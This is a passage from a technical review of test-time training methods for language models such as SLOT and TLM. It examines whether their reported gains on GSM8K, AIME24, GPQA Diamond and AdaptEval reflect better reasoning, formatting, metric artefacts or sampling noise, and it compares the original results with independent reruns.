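- **The reference answer becomes more probable.** This is the claim that the cross-gradient argument supports. Checking it requires a reference answer.
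- **The generated answer becomes correct.** Checking this requires someone or something to grade the model's output.

The second claim can hold while the third fails. Suppose the reference answer is "The answer is 42", with one token per word. Before training, the model gives the first three tokens a probability of 0.5 each and "42" a probability of 0.3. After training, it gives the first three 0.8 each and "42" 0.2. The average NLL falls from 0.82 to 0.57, although "42", the only token that matters, has become less probable.

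The opposite can happen too, since a model may give a correct answer in words that differ from the reference. Xu and colleagues similarly note that ROUGE-Lsum penalises valid paraphrases.

In the experiments, the probability of the reference answer and the quality of the output, as measured by ROUGE-Lsum, did not always improve together. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one step with learned rates cut the answer NLL from 2.2114 to 1.6598 but also lowered ROUGE-Lsum from 0.2327 to 0.2237. After five steps, the NLL was slightly worse than after one, at 1.7048, but ROUGE-Lsum had risen to 0.2733.

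The link between perplexity and accuracy also depends on how a test is scored. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) measured the correlation between the two in compressed language models. Its magnitude was 0.77 on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most probable of four sentence endings, but only 0.20 on BoolQ, where yes-or-no questions are scored on a single token. It was 0.45 on WinoGrande, whose designers had removed questions that a model could answer from surface patterns in the wording.

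### Do prompts with lower perplexity work better?

Studies of prompt wording offer some indirect support for the hypothesis. In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model does better on a task when the prompt has lower perplexity. They collected roughly 100 to 180 wordings of the instruction for each of nine tasks, mostly by automatic paraphrasing. They measured the perplexity of each wording together with the task's input, averaged it over 1,000 inputs, and compared the average with performance.

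On a news classification task, OPT-175B scored 40.9% when asked "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% when asked "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" Across all the wordings for this task, lower perplexity went with higher accuracy (correlation −0.77). Most of the other tasks showed a weaker correlation in the same direction. On film reviews, however, OPT-175B tended to give the correct label a higher probability when the wording had higher perplexity.

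Gonen and colleagues then used perplexity to choose prompts without labels. The three wordings with the lowest perplexity beat the hand-written ones by an average of 1.8 percentage points with OPT-175B and 2.3 with another large model, Bloom. On some tasks they did much worse, including by 12.5 points for Bloom on the news task.

Part of the correlation may come from features of the prompt that happen to lower its perplexity. In the translation task, prompts with quotation marks around the words had lower perplexity and worked better. When Gonen and colleagues looked only at these prompts, the correlations for OPT-175B weakened from around −0.45 to between −0.28 and −0.38.

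Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report in *FamiCom* that the relationship between perplexity and accuracy is no longer obvious on tasks that take more reasoning steps. Across 28 multiple-choice tasks, a score for how many steps a question requires predicted accuracy better than a score for how familiar the model was with the question's key words (rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.43). The familiarity score used the similarity between key words instead of perplexity. Choosing prompts by perplexity still helped on simpler classification tasks, with an average gain of 3.3 points over the original instructions on Mistral-7B.

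*Sample Design Engineering* (2024) provides a small counterexample. It compared ways of formatting a model's output. JSON, a structured data format, had the lowest perplexity, but it did no better than plain lines with prompting and did worse after fine-tuning.

These studies vary the wording given to a fixed model, whereas test-time training updates the model itself. Gonen and colleagues attribute a wording's low perplexity to the model having seen similar text in pre-training, where it probably also saw what usually follows such text. If one wording has a perplexity of 10 and another has 25, a few training steps might bring the second down to 10, but they would not give the model the experience that may have made the first work well.

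### Training on instructions as well as answers

Instruction tuning is closer to test-time training because it changes the model. Developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses. They normally compute the loss on the response alone, but several groups have tried including the instruction.

In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave full weight to the loss on both instructions and responses. They excluded the template tokens that mark where each part begins, whereas test-time methods usually train on them. Including the instruction loss helped most when instructions were long and responses short, or when there were few training examples. After training on a set of about 1,000 examples, the average loss on responses from a different dataset was 1.17, compared with 1.32 for ordinary instruction tuning. Training on the instructions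 thus made unseen responses more probable, which appears to support the hypothesis.

However, Shi and colleagues attribute the gain from including instructions in training to less overfitting. Loss on the training responses was higher than with ordinary tuning (1.45 compared with 1.37). Their average scores over 18 language tasks fit this explanation. The original Llama-2-7B scored 49.32, and ordinary tuning lowered this score with all seven training datasets. Including the instructions always gave a better score than ordinary tuning, but it beat the original model with only one dataset. Most of the benefit on these tasks therefore came from reducing the damage done by training on responses. Input perplexity minimisation does not train on responses, so it cannot gain in this way.

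Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, varied the weight on the prompt between 0 and 1. When responses were much shorter than the prompts, they estimated the best overall weight at about 0.24. They found no significant effect on two datasets with longer responses. They also explain the benefit as regularisation, meaning that the extra loss helps keep the model from fitting the training responses too closely.

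The most relevant experiment is in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025), which varied the training weights on prompts and responses separately. Models trained only on prompts, using 150,000 from a diverse dataset, improved on the original models on four of five benchmarks. With two smaller datasets, one of 52,000 prompts and one of 1,000, the improvement was mainly on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions that a program can verify. Unlabelled prompts can therefore teach a model something useful, but the broad gains came from a very large number of them, and an adapter trained on one prompt and then discarded has far less to learn from.

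Chatterjee and colleagues also measured how tuning changed the probabilities of prompts and reference responses. In the Llama and Gemma models, ordinary tuning made the prompts less probable and left the responses about as probable as before. With the best weights for those models, the prompts became more probable, while the responses were about as probable as under ordinary tuning or less so, but average benchmark scores were higher. If the same can happen at test time, a method could improve the model's output without making the reference answer more probable, and the cross-gradient argument would not explain the improvement.

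## How does it change the way a model reasons?

*SLOT* shows most directly what the update does to an answer, because it adds the same shift, $W\delta$, to the logits at every position. Computing that shift shows which tokens the update favours. A LoRA has no single list of favoured tokens, because its effect varies from one position to the next.

The paper ranks these shifts for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K after five update steps. "Reasoning", "think" and "thinking" rose most. Digits such as 0, 1, 2 and 3 fell, as did the modal verbs "should", "will" and "can". The end-of-text token, which the model produces to end its output, fell furthest. The SLOT researchers infer that the update encourages more thorough reasoning and tends to make it longer.

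### From a lower score to longer working

Subtracting $c$ from the logit of the end-of-text token multiplies the odds of stopping by $e^{-c}$ at every position. Suppose a model stops after each sentence with probability 0.5, so it writes two sentences on average. With $c=1$, the probability drops to 0.27 and the average rises to 3.7 sentences. The extra sentences might contain a step the model would otherwise have left out.

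The published GSM8K outputs put the working in one tagged block and the answer in another. The model ends its working by writing a closing tag, and it normally reaches the end-of-text token only after the answer. Suppressing that token lengthens the working only if the model would have stopped partway through it. Otherwise, it adds text after the answer, which doesn't affect the reasoning.

### The GSM8K result and a missing division

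SLOT raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K from 57.54% to 66.19%, or from 759 to 873 correct answers on the 1,319 test questions. Format accuracy, which measures how often the output follows the required layout, also rose. Both measures kept improving as the number of update steps increased from zero to five.

The appendix to *SLOT* shows some outputs with and without the update. One question says that each duck needs 3.5 pounds of insects a week and asks how much a flock of ten needs per day. The unadapted model writes that it will calculate the weekly total and then divide by seven. It ends its reasoning without doing any arithmetic and answers 35 pounds per day, which is the weekly total.

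With SLOT, the model multiplies 3.5 by 10 to get 35 pounds a week, notes that a week has seven days, and gives the correct answer of 5, although it mistakenly writes the last calculation as 35 times 7 instead of 35 divided by 7. Similarly, on a question about the price of cups, the unadapted model describes a plan and then gives $100 per cup without working through the steps, while the adapted model works through each step and reaches the correct price of $145.

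The unadapted model's outputs in these two examples already use the required tags, so a formatting error can't explain the wrong answers. But the researchers chose the examples, and nothing indicates how many of the 114 extra correct answers are like these two.

It is also odd that the adapted answers contain more digits than the unadapted ones, since the update lowers the scores of digits. The shift cannot have caused this directly. A more likely explanation is that it changed a word early in the working, and the frozen model then continued as it usually does from such an opening. In all three published pairs, the two outputs differ by the second word. In two of them, the unadapted answer starts with "To" and the adapted one with "First". (If the researchers sampled the outputs at random, chance alone could produce differences like these.)

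The adapted model's working for the ducks question is roughly 80 words long, compared with 40 without adaptation. If that were typical, SLOT should have nearly doubled the answering time, but three update steps added only 3.5% in the earlier timing test. Either most answers grew much less than this one, or the unadapted model spent a similar amount of extra time writing text after its answers. The second explanation is plausible, because *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) reports that Qwen models, before reinforcement learning, frequently finished their working and then started a new user turn.

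### More careful reasoning, or the prompt's own words?

The token ranking could mean that training on the prompt elicits more careful reasoning, or only that it makes the model repeat words from a prompt that asks for reasoning in a set format.

The experiment used what *SLOT* calls "the popular reasoning template". Judging by the outputs, this template has the model put its working inside "think" tags and its result inside "answer" tags. *PrAg-PO* (2026) trains models on a range of prompt templates, including one of this type. That template contains the phrase "reasoning process" twice, once in the instruction and once in a sample layout, and repeats the word "think" in its tags. *SLOT*'s wording was probably similar.

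A token's score tends to rise if its frequency in the prompt, $f$, exceeds the model's average probability for it, $p$, as the earlier gradient derivation showed. The table applies this to an invented prompt with 200 predictions. The last column averages over 1,000 prompts that share a template. Only one of these prompts mentions ducks.

| Token | Times it occurs | Sum of the model's probabilities for it | $f-p$ in this prompt | Average $f-p$ |
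|---|---|---|---|---|
| reasoning | 3 | 1.4 | +0.0080 | +0.0080 |
| ducks | 2 | 0.5 | +0.0075 | about 0 |
| end of text | 0 | 0.4 | −0.0020 | −0.0020 |

In this prompt, the update favours "ducks" almost as strongly as "reasoning". But the next question is about cups or a dehumidifier, and it uses the same template. If the published ranking averages over questions, which seems likely, the template's words will rank highest. "Thinking" could rise even if the template doesn't contain it, because its row in the output matrix probably resembles the row for "think".

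The fall of the end-of-text token needs no explanation in terms of reasoning either. That token doesn't occur in the middle of a prompt, so its frequency is zero, but the model gives it some probability wherever a text might plausibly end. Training on a cake recipe would tend to push it down too. (AdamW and similarities between rows of the output matrix make the exact order harder to predict.)

The SLOT paper suggests that the digits fall because they carry little information specific to the question, but the loss doesn't measure how much information a token carries about the question. A digit tends to fall if the model gave it, on average, more probability than its share of the prompt's tokens, for instance because the model gave numbers a high probability at several points where the prompt had a word.

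Repetition would therefore produce roughly this ranking, so the ranking on its own is weak evidence of deeper reasoning. Better reasoning is still possible, because repeating the right word may be enough to start it.

### How a word can set off reasoning

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, fixed the first two tokens of a model's answer without changing its weights. They made Olmo-3-7B begin with a full stop and a blank line, followed by "Okay". Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 42% to 78%. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%.

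In the data from a late phase of Olmo's training, 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples begin with "okay". To test whether this association is why "okay" triggers reasoning, Wang and colleagues repeated a shortened version of that phase, replacing every "okay" in the data with "chicken". They then made the model start its answers with "Chicken". It scored 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. A word can therefore trigger reasoning because of what followed it in training, regardless of its meaning.

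SLOT may work in a similar way, by making openings that usually precede careful working more likely. Single-layer experiments by Sinii and colleagues are consistent with this, since most of the benefit of their last-layer vector on Qwen2.5-Math-7B came from starting the answer with "To". In all three of SLOT's published pairs, however, the unadapted answer opens with "To". A good opening for one model and prompt may be a poor one for another, and Wang and colleagues found that the best cue varied with both.

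Sinii and colleagues also looked at a vector one layer earlier. Besides "To", it made words that describe a process more likely, for example "calculations" where the model would have written "solution". They suggest that this may deter the model from finishing too soon. The SLOT paper offers a similar interpretation, but Sinii and colleagues trained their vector to produce correct answers, so the fact that it makes a word more likely is some evidence that the word helps. SLOT makes words more likely because they occur in the prompt.

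### Small additions trained in other ways

Training a vector with a reward can produce large improvements. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector per layer with reinforcement learning and kept the original weights frozen. They rewarded the model when it put the correct answer in a box. This raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 66.03% to 87.22%, the same score as training all the weights.

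Across the study's 16 combinations of model, training set and test set, the vectors equalled or beat full training in six and fell short by up to 6.9 points in the others. The researchers conclude that the reasoning skills already exist in the base model and that training amplifies them. This conclusion depends on their working assumption that a vector can only strengthen features the network already has. Some of the improvement probably also comes from better formatting. Adding a few vectors raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on GSM8K from 0.63% to 73.84%, so the original model was probably not failing at arithmetic alone.

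Training can find a useful vector even without a reward. One method adds a vector of fixed length at an early layer and trains it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In a test on the base version of Qwen-1.8B, the training used a single arithmetic prompt, which included an example with its answer but no working. The unadapted model solved 11% of other problems of the same form. Of 32 vectors trained on the prompt, seven made the model write out its working, and one of these raised accuracy to 63%. With this vector, the model responded to the training prompt with a wrong guess and then a correct calculation.

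Both results show that a small addition can elicit reasoning a model is already capable of, but neither used SLOT's objective. The rewarded vectors were trained on thousands of problems with known answers. The unsupervised vectors were optimised to cause any large change in the activations, and someone had to look through the outputs to find which vectors were useful. Minimising the perplexity of that arithmetic prompt might even have suppressed the reasoning, because the prompt's solved example went straight to the answer.

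### How much of the gain could be formatting?

If a grader accepts only answers in the required place, a model can score higher by following the layout more often. Suppose that Qwen2.5-7B is right 75% of the time when it follows the layout, with or without SLOT. An increase in format accuracy from 76.7% to 88.3% would then account for the entire gain on GSM8K, with no improvement in reasoning.

Templates can have effects of this size. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), two sets of Qwen2.5-Math results with a template modelled on DeepSeek-R1 averaged 7.9% and 0.0% across five maths benchmarks. The models did best with no template. In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, measured accuracy collapsed when Qwen models started a new user turn, because this broke the automatic grader.

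SLOT's baseline of 57.54% on GSM8K also looks low for Qwen2.5-7B. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the model a score of 49.8 on MATH, whose competition problems are much harder than GSM8K's grade-school problems. The prompts differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that SLOT's template lowered the baseline score.

SLOT's benefit doesn't seem to depend on think tags in particular. *Beyond Confidence* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026) retested SLOT, and its example prompt for the Qwen maths models asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer. The average gain over five benchmarks was 8.0 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 1.7 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The smaller gain on Llama fits the formatting explanation, since instruction-tuned models already tend to follow a requested layout, but it could equally reflect other differences between the two models. Because the prompt still asks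 for reasoning, the result doesn't separate elicitation from repetition.

### Experiments that would tell the readings apart

Several controls would help, none of which the SLOT paper reports:

- Change the template so that it asks for the same layout without words such as "think" and "reasoning", perhaps with blocks called "part A" and "part B". If the gain depends on repeating those words, it should shrink.
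- Average the vectors from other questions and apply this fixed shift to every prompt, or train one vector on the template with no question in it. If a shared shift works just as well, training on the individual question adds nothing.
- Lower only the end-of-text logit, by the same amount as SLOT does, and measure how much of the gain this reproduces. One can also cut off adapted and unadapted answers at the same length before grading them.
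- Grade the final answer wherever it appears in the output, so that a layout error doesn't count as a reasoning error.

Wang and colleagues tested whether longer answers explained the improvement from their "Okay" opening, which increased the average answer from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens. When they cut the answers off at equal lengths, the opening still gave higher accuracy at every limit from 1,000 tokens upwards. Some other openings made answers about twice as long as "Okay" did but scored below the unmodified model, so in their experiment, at least, extra length alone was not enough to improve accuracy.

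Another approach is to examine the model's written reasoning. No study appears to have counted how often a model checks its work or backtracks before and after a prompt-only update, or measured how the length of its reasoning changes. Such a study could use the method from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, which counts self-reflection by searching for keywords and cross-checking the results with a language model. For SLOT, the keywords would need to be chosen carefully, because the update directly makes words like "think" more likely, and a model could use them more often without checking anything.

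Gu and colleagues avoid that problem by having another language model divide each answer into steps and judge whether each step is correct, with the final answer hidden. They applied this to two methods that train a shared prefix to make the model more confident in its own output. One of the methods also keeps that confidence stable under small disturbances. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 85.2% of steps were correct with the stable version, compared with 82.7% for confidence alone. The stable version also committed too early to an answer or line of reasoning in 17.2% of cases, compared with 18.8%. Gu and colleagues did not report this analysis for SLOT, although they had run SLOT on the same model and benchmark.

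## How much does accuracy improve, and how reliable are the figures?

Besides the GSM8K result, *SLOT* gives scores before and after adaptation for twelve open-weight models on three tests. AIME24 has 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. MATH500 has 500 competition problems. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, so random guessing scores about 25%.

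The table shows the percentage of correct answers without SLOT and with three SLOT update steps. The R1-Distill models are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1.

| Model | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.67 → 10.00 | 43.00 → 43.00 | 27.78 → 27.27 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 13.33 → 20.00 | 57.60 → 58.80 | 25.76 → 32.83 |
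| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.67 → 10.00 | 69.80 → 69.60 | 35.86 → 37.88 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.33 → 13.33 | 65.00 → 66.00 | 36.36 → 42.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.67 → 10.00 | 50.40 → 49.80 | 29.29 → 35.86 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 26.67 → 26.67 | 77.00 → 78.00 | 54.04 → 55.05 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 26.67 → 30.00 | 84.40 → 85.40 | 31.82 → 35.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50.00 → 56.67 | 93.40 → 93.80 | 51.01 → 51.52 |
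| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 66.67 → 73.33 | 95.00 → 95.80 | 60.10 → 61.62 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 70.00 → 80.00 | 96.80 → 96.20 | 65.66 → 64.65 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 36.67 → 50.00 | 86.80 → 88.00 | 47.47 → 51.52 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 63.33 → 73.33 | 95.80 → 96.00 | 65.66 → 68.69 |

The average gain is 6.4 percentage points on AIME24, 2.9 on GPQA Diamond and 0.45 on MATH500. On MATH500, no model's score changed by more than 1.2 points. The distilled models already scored 84% or more and had little room to improve, but the others started between 43% and 77% and their scores barely changed either.

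The SLOT researchers highlight a score of 68.69% on GPQA Diamond as the best for an open model of about 70 billion parameters. SLOT raised that model's score from 65.66%, a gain of six correct answers. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen distillation also scored 65.66% without SLOT, but got two fewer answers right with it.

They also tested an older model, Qwen-7B, on C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam covering 52 subjects. Its average rose from 62.64% to 63.69%. Science and engineering subjects gained 4.19 points, social science stayed level, humanities lost 1.21 and the remaining group lost 1.47. The biggest gain, 8.55 points, was on C-Eval Hard, which consists of eight of the 20 science and engineering subjects. Because the published averages weight all subjects equally, these figures imply that the other 44 subjects lost about 0.3 points on average, so the whole improvement came from C-Eval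 Hard. The same model also rose from 29.9% to 31.7% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, which means it solved three more problems.

### What a 30-question test can show

Each AIME24 question is worth 3.33 points. Without SLOT, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved 8 of the 30. A standard way to express the uncertainty in a score $\hat p$ on $n$ questions is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

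With $\hat p=8/30$, $n=30$ and $z=1.96$, the 95% confidence interval runs from 14% to 44%. A score of 8 out of 30 is compatible with a model that would solve any percentage in that range on a very large set of similar problems.

The researchers ran this model on AIME24 with one to five update steps at each of four learning rates. The scores ranged from 23.33% to 40.00%, all within that interval. *SLOT* describes the best score, reached with four or five steps at a learning rate of 0.05, as an improvement of 13.33 points. But the researchers used the same 30 questions to identify the best settings and to measure the improvement.

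Suppose SLOT had no effect and every run solved each question with probability 8/30. A single run would then get 12 or more right 7.8% of the time, but at least one of 20 independent runs would do so 80% of the time. (The real chance is lower. Some problems are easy for this model and others are hopeless, so its scores vary less from run to run than this calculation assumes.)

The ablation also disagrees with the main results. At the default setting of three steps and a learning rate of 0.01, this model scores 30.00% in the main table but 26.67% in the ablation, the same as without SLOT. That difference, which is also the entire gain in the main table, amounts to one question. SLOT's vector starts at zero and its training involves no random choices, so the two runs probably differed in how the model sampled its answers.

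The Wilson interval describes a single score. To compare two scores on the same questions, it is better to look at the answers that changed. If SLOT had no effect, a changed answer would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The largest gain on AIME24 was four questions, for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Even if no other answers changed, all four would go the same way by chance one time in eight, so no single AIME24 row can be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

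R1-Distill-Llama-70B's net gain on GPQA is six answers out of 198. If SLOT corrected six answers and spoiled none, the gain is just significant at the 5% level, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 3% of the time. If it corrected seven and spoiled one, that probability is 7%, and the gain is not significant. *SLOT* reports only totals, but more than eight answers probably changed because the model writes a long chain of reasoning for each question, so the gain is probably not significant.

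The AIME24 results are more convincing taken together. Eleven models improved, one stayed the same and none got worse. If each change were a coin toss, all eleven would go the same way about once in a thousand times. On GPQA Diamond, ten models improved and two got worse, and a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur by chance about 4% of the time. On MATH500, eight improved and three got worse, which could easily happen by chance.

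This calculation assumes that the researchers did not choose among several runs. If someone compared the best of five SLOT runs with a single baseline run, SLOT would win five times in six even if it had no effect, ignoring ties, and would win all eleven comparisons 13% of the time. The paper gives no sign of such selection, though the mismatch with the ablation shows that at least one model was run more than once at the default setting.

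Every AIME24 score in the main table corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 30, which suggests one run per model. *Best-of-∞* (2025), a study of combining many answers from language models, uses the same three tests and estimates each score from at least 80 generations per model and dataset.

### Reruns of SLOT

In *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time*, Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested SLOT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B alongside their own method, which trains a similar vector mid-answer whenever the model becomes uncertain. With SLOT, accuracy on AIME24 rose from 13.3% to 20.0%, the same figures as in the original SLOT paper. On problems from the AMC, an easier contest, it stayed at 35.0%. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable token, so a rerun with the same prompt and code should give nearly the same answers. The matching AIME24 figures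 therefore show that others can reproduce the result on those 30 questions, but add little evidence about whether SLOT helps on new ones.

Mu and colleagues' five-run averages for unadapted models cast doubt on SLOT's largest gain. In the original SLOT paper, R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved from 36.67% to 50.00% on AIME24, but Mu and colleagues measured 48.0% for this model without SLOT. The two papers' sampling settings may have differed, but an unusually low baseline run would explain most of the 13-point gain. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Mu and colleagues' average of 49.3% is close to the original baseline of 50.00%.

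Gu and colleagues did the most extensive rerun of SLOT, using it as one of several baselines for their own method. They averaged scores over eight random seeds on AIME24 and on AMC23, a set of 40 contest problems, because scores fluctuate more on small tests. They ran the other tests once each. They say they used official implementations and the original settings where these were available.

| Model | Test | *SLOT* | Gu and colleagues |
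|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AIME24 | 6.67 → 10.00 | 6.7 → 10.0 |
| | MATH500 | 43.00 → 43.00 | 39.4 → 43.4 |
| | GPQA Diamond | 27.78 → 27.27 | 20.2 → 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME24 | 13.33 → 20.00 | 14.6 → 18.8 |
| | MATH500 | 57.60 → 58.80 | 52.2 → 58.8 |
| | GPQA Diamond | 25.76 → 32.83 | 31.8 → 32.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME24 | 6.67 → 10.00 | 7.5 → 9.2 |
| | MATH500 | 50.40 → 49.80 | 47.4 → 48.8 |
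| | GPQA Diamond | 29.29 → 35.86 | 28.3 → 33.8 |

(Gu and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of the Llama model. *SLOT* does not label its 8B model that way.)

The original and rerun scores differ by at most 2.1 points with SLOT, but by up to 7.6 without it. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GPQA Diamond, SLOT's gain fell from 7.07 points in the original to 1.0 in the rerun because the unadapted model scored higher. Mu and colleagues also measured 31.8% for the unadapted model on that benchmark, averaged over five runs. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH500, SLOT made no difference in the original but added 4.0 points in the rerun, where the unadapted model scored lower.

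One possible explanation is that Gu and colleagues ran SLOT much as in the original paper but prompted the unadapted model differently. Either way, the gain depends heavily on how well the baseline is set up. The 20.2% on GPQA Diamond is below chance, which suggests that the grader could not parse some of that model's answers.

The eight seeds help separate SLOT's effect from the luck of a single run. Across the three models, correct answers on AIME24 rose from 69 to 91 out of 720 attempts, a gain of 3.1 points with a standard error of at most 1.7. This gain is suggestive, and smaller than the 4.4 points implied by the original figures for these models. All the runs use the same 30 problems, so they are weak evidence of how SLOT would do on another year's exam.

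On AMC23, the smaller Qwen model rose from 34.7% to 47.2% and the larger from 44.4% to 56.2%, gains too large to be explained by sampling chance. The Llama model fell from 24.7% to 23.8%. The contrast was similar on Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 29.4% and the Llama model from 22.1% to 22.8%. These two benchmarks, neither of which the original paper used, account for about 70% of SLOT's average gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the rerun.

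### TLM on AdaptEval

Hu and colleagues built AdaptEval to test whether a model can adapt to a new field or type of task. It has ten datasets in three groups, with 5,000 randomly chosen questions in each:

- **DomainBench** covers geography, agriculture, medicine and finance.
- **InstructionBench** contains general requests from Alpaca-GPT4, Dolly and InstructionWild.
- **ReasoningBench** contains mathematics problems from GSM8K and MetaMath, and logic questions from LogiQA, which draws on China's civil service exam.

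The main metric for the first two groups is ROUGE-Lsum, the word-overlap score. For the third, it is exact match, the share of final answers that match the reference. The table gives results for four of the ten datasets under the offline protocol.

| Model | Medicine (ROUGE-Lsum) | Dolly (ROUGE-Lsum) | GSM8K (exact match) | LogiQA (exact match) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1411 → 0.2308 | 0.3378 → 0.3470 | 0.7756 → 0.9096 | 0.4194 → 0.4572 |
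| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.1265 → 0.2372 | 0.3671 → 0.3785 | 0.7610 → 0.8074 | 0.4550 → 0.4868 |
| Llama2-13B-chat | 0.1315 → 0.2179 | 0.2892 → 0.3007 | 0.3458 → 0.3508 | 0.3992 → 0.4124 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.1313 → 0.2394 | 0.3121 → 0.3177 | 0.8378 → 0.8424 | 0.5952 → 0.6046 |

TLM beat the unadapted model on every dataset with all four models. Hu and colleagues report a relative improvement of at least 20% on DomainBench, but their tables include two smaller ones, 15.9% for Llama2-13B-chat on finance and 16.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on geography. Most of the benefit came from training on the questions at all, rather than from the rule that favours high-perplexity ones. Without that rule, Llama3-8B-Instruct still reached 0.2326 on medicine.

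### What word overlap measures

ROUGE-Lsum is based on the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that occur in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. For two one-sentence texts, with $m$ words in the reference, $n$ in the model's answer and $L$ in the common subsequence, the score is

$$F_1=\frac{2L}{m+n}$$

For longer texts, the metric compares sentences and combines the results.

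Answer length strongly affects the score. One question in the agriculture data asks why cassava grown from stem cuttings matures faster than cassava grown from seed, and its reference answer has 21 words. Under the one-sentence formula, a 200-word answer that included all 21 in order would score only 0.19, while a 24-word answer with nine of them in order would score 0.40, even if it gave the wrong reason. The unadapted models scored around 0.08 to 0.10 on this dataset, as one would expect when chatty answers are marked against short references. TLM may have raised the scores partly by shortening the answers, and comparing answer lengths would help to settle this.

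A single important word has very little effect on the score. In the medical example where the doctor suggests delirium, the reference answer is 58 words long, so an answer that changed "delirium" to "dementia" and copied everything else would score 0.98. Stock phrases such as "Based on what you've described" count as much as the diagnosis.

ChatGPT generated the medical dialogues, GPT-4 wrote the Alpaca-GPT4 answers, and some of the finance data came from GPT-3.5. A higher score on these datasets therefore partly means that the model sounds more like an older OpenAI model. The finance set also includes general requests, such as the example that Hu and colleagues print, which asks for a Halloween outfit. People wrote the answers in Dolly. The reference answer in the paper's Dolly example is "Marshan Lynch", a misspelling of the American football player Marshawn Lynch's name, so a model that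 spelled it correctly would lose half the marks.

Hu and colleagues also report two measures that don't depend on exact word matches. BERTScore compares texts using a language model's internal representations, and BLEURT is a model trained to predict human ratings. On medicine, both support the ROUGE result for Llama3-8B-Instruct, with BERTScore rising from 0.6628 to 0.7095 and BLEURT from −0.7486 to −0.4781. On agriculture, the same model's BERTScore fell from 0.6666 to 0.6526 even though its ROUGE-Lsum rose by more than half. For Llama3.2-3B-Instruct on geography, BLEURT fell while ROUGE-Lsum rose.

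### The GSM8K gain

Exact match avoids these problems because each question has a definite answer. With 5,000 questions, sampling uncertainty is only about one point, so the 13.4-point gain of Llama3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K is too large to be sampling noise. The 0.46-point gain for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct amounts to 23 questions and could easily be noise.

The 3-billion-parameter model ended up well ahead of the other three, which is strange, especially since TLM's learning rate was fifty times lower for reasoning than for the specialist fields. The choice of questions may have contributed. Hu and colleagues combined GSM8K's training and test sets before sampling, so around 85% of their questions came from the training set, which developers often include in their models' training data. If Llama3.2-3B-Instruct had already seen the solutions, training on the questions might have helped it recall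 them. Scoring the test-set questions separately would check this. Alternatively, the adapted model may have more often written its final answers in a form the grader could read.

### A second measurement of TLM

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models*, ran TLM as a baseline with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their study is not fully independent, because Jinwu Hu is a lead author of both papers. It also used the online protocol and a slightly newer model, so it does not directly repeat the offline experiment.

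| Dataset | Hu and colleagues, offline | Zheng and colleagues, online |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.2450 → 0.3212 | 0.2441 → 0.2620 |
| Agriculture | 0.0834 → 0.1319 | 0.0876 → 0.0956 |
| Medicine | 0.1265 → 0.2372 | 0.1356 → 0.1372 |
| Finance | 0.2329 → 0.3242 | 0.2251 → 0.2295 |
| GSM8K | 0.7610 → 0.8074 | 0.8249 → 0.8506 |

Across the four specialist fields, the average improvement was 47% in the original study and less than 5% in the second. The change of protocol cannot explain the whole gap, since Hu and colleagues' own online run improved the average by 19%. On medicine, Zheng and colleagues found that TLM slightly lowered BERTScore and BLEURT scores.

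The GSM8K result is more reliable. Zheng and colleagues used only the 1,319 test questions, and TLM answered 34 more of them correctly. This gain is statistically significant by the coin-toss argument unless more than about 280 answers changed. TLM helped little on harder problems. Accuracy rose from 49.2% to 50.0% on MATH-500 and fell from 20.96% to 19.49% on Minerva, while the number of correct answers on AIME24 rose from one to two.

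### Which models researchers have tested

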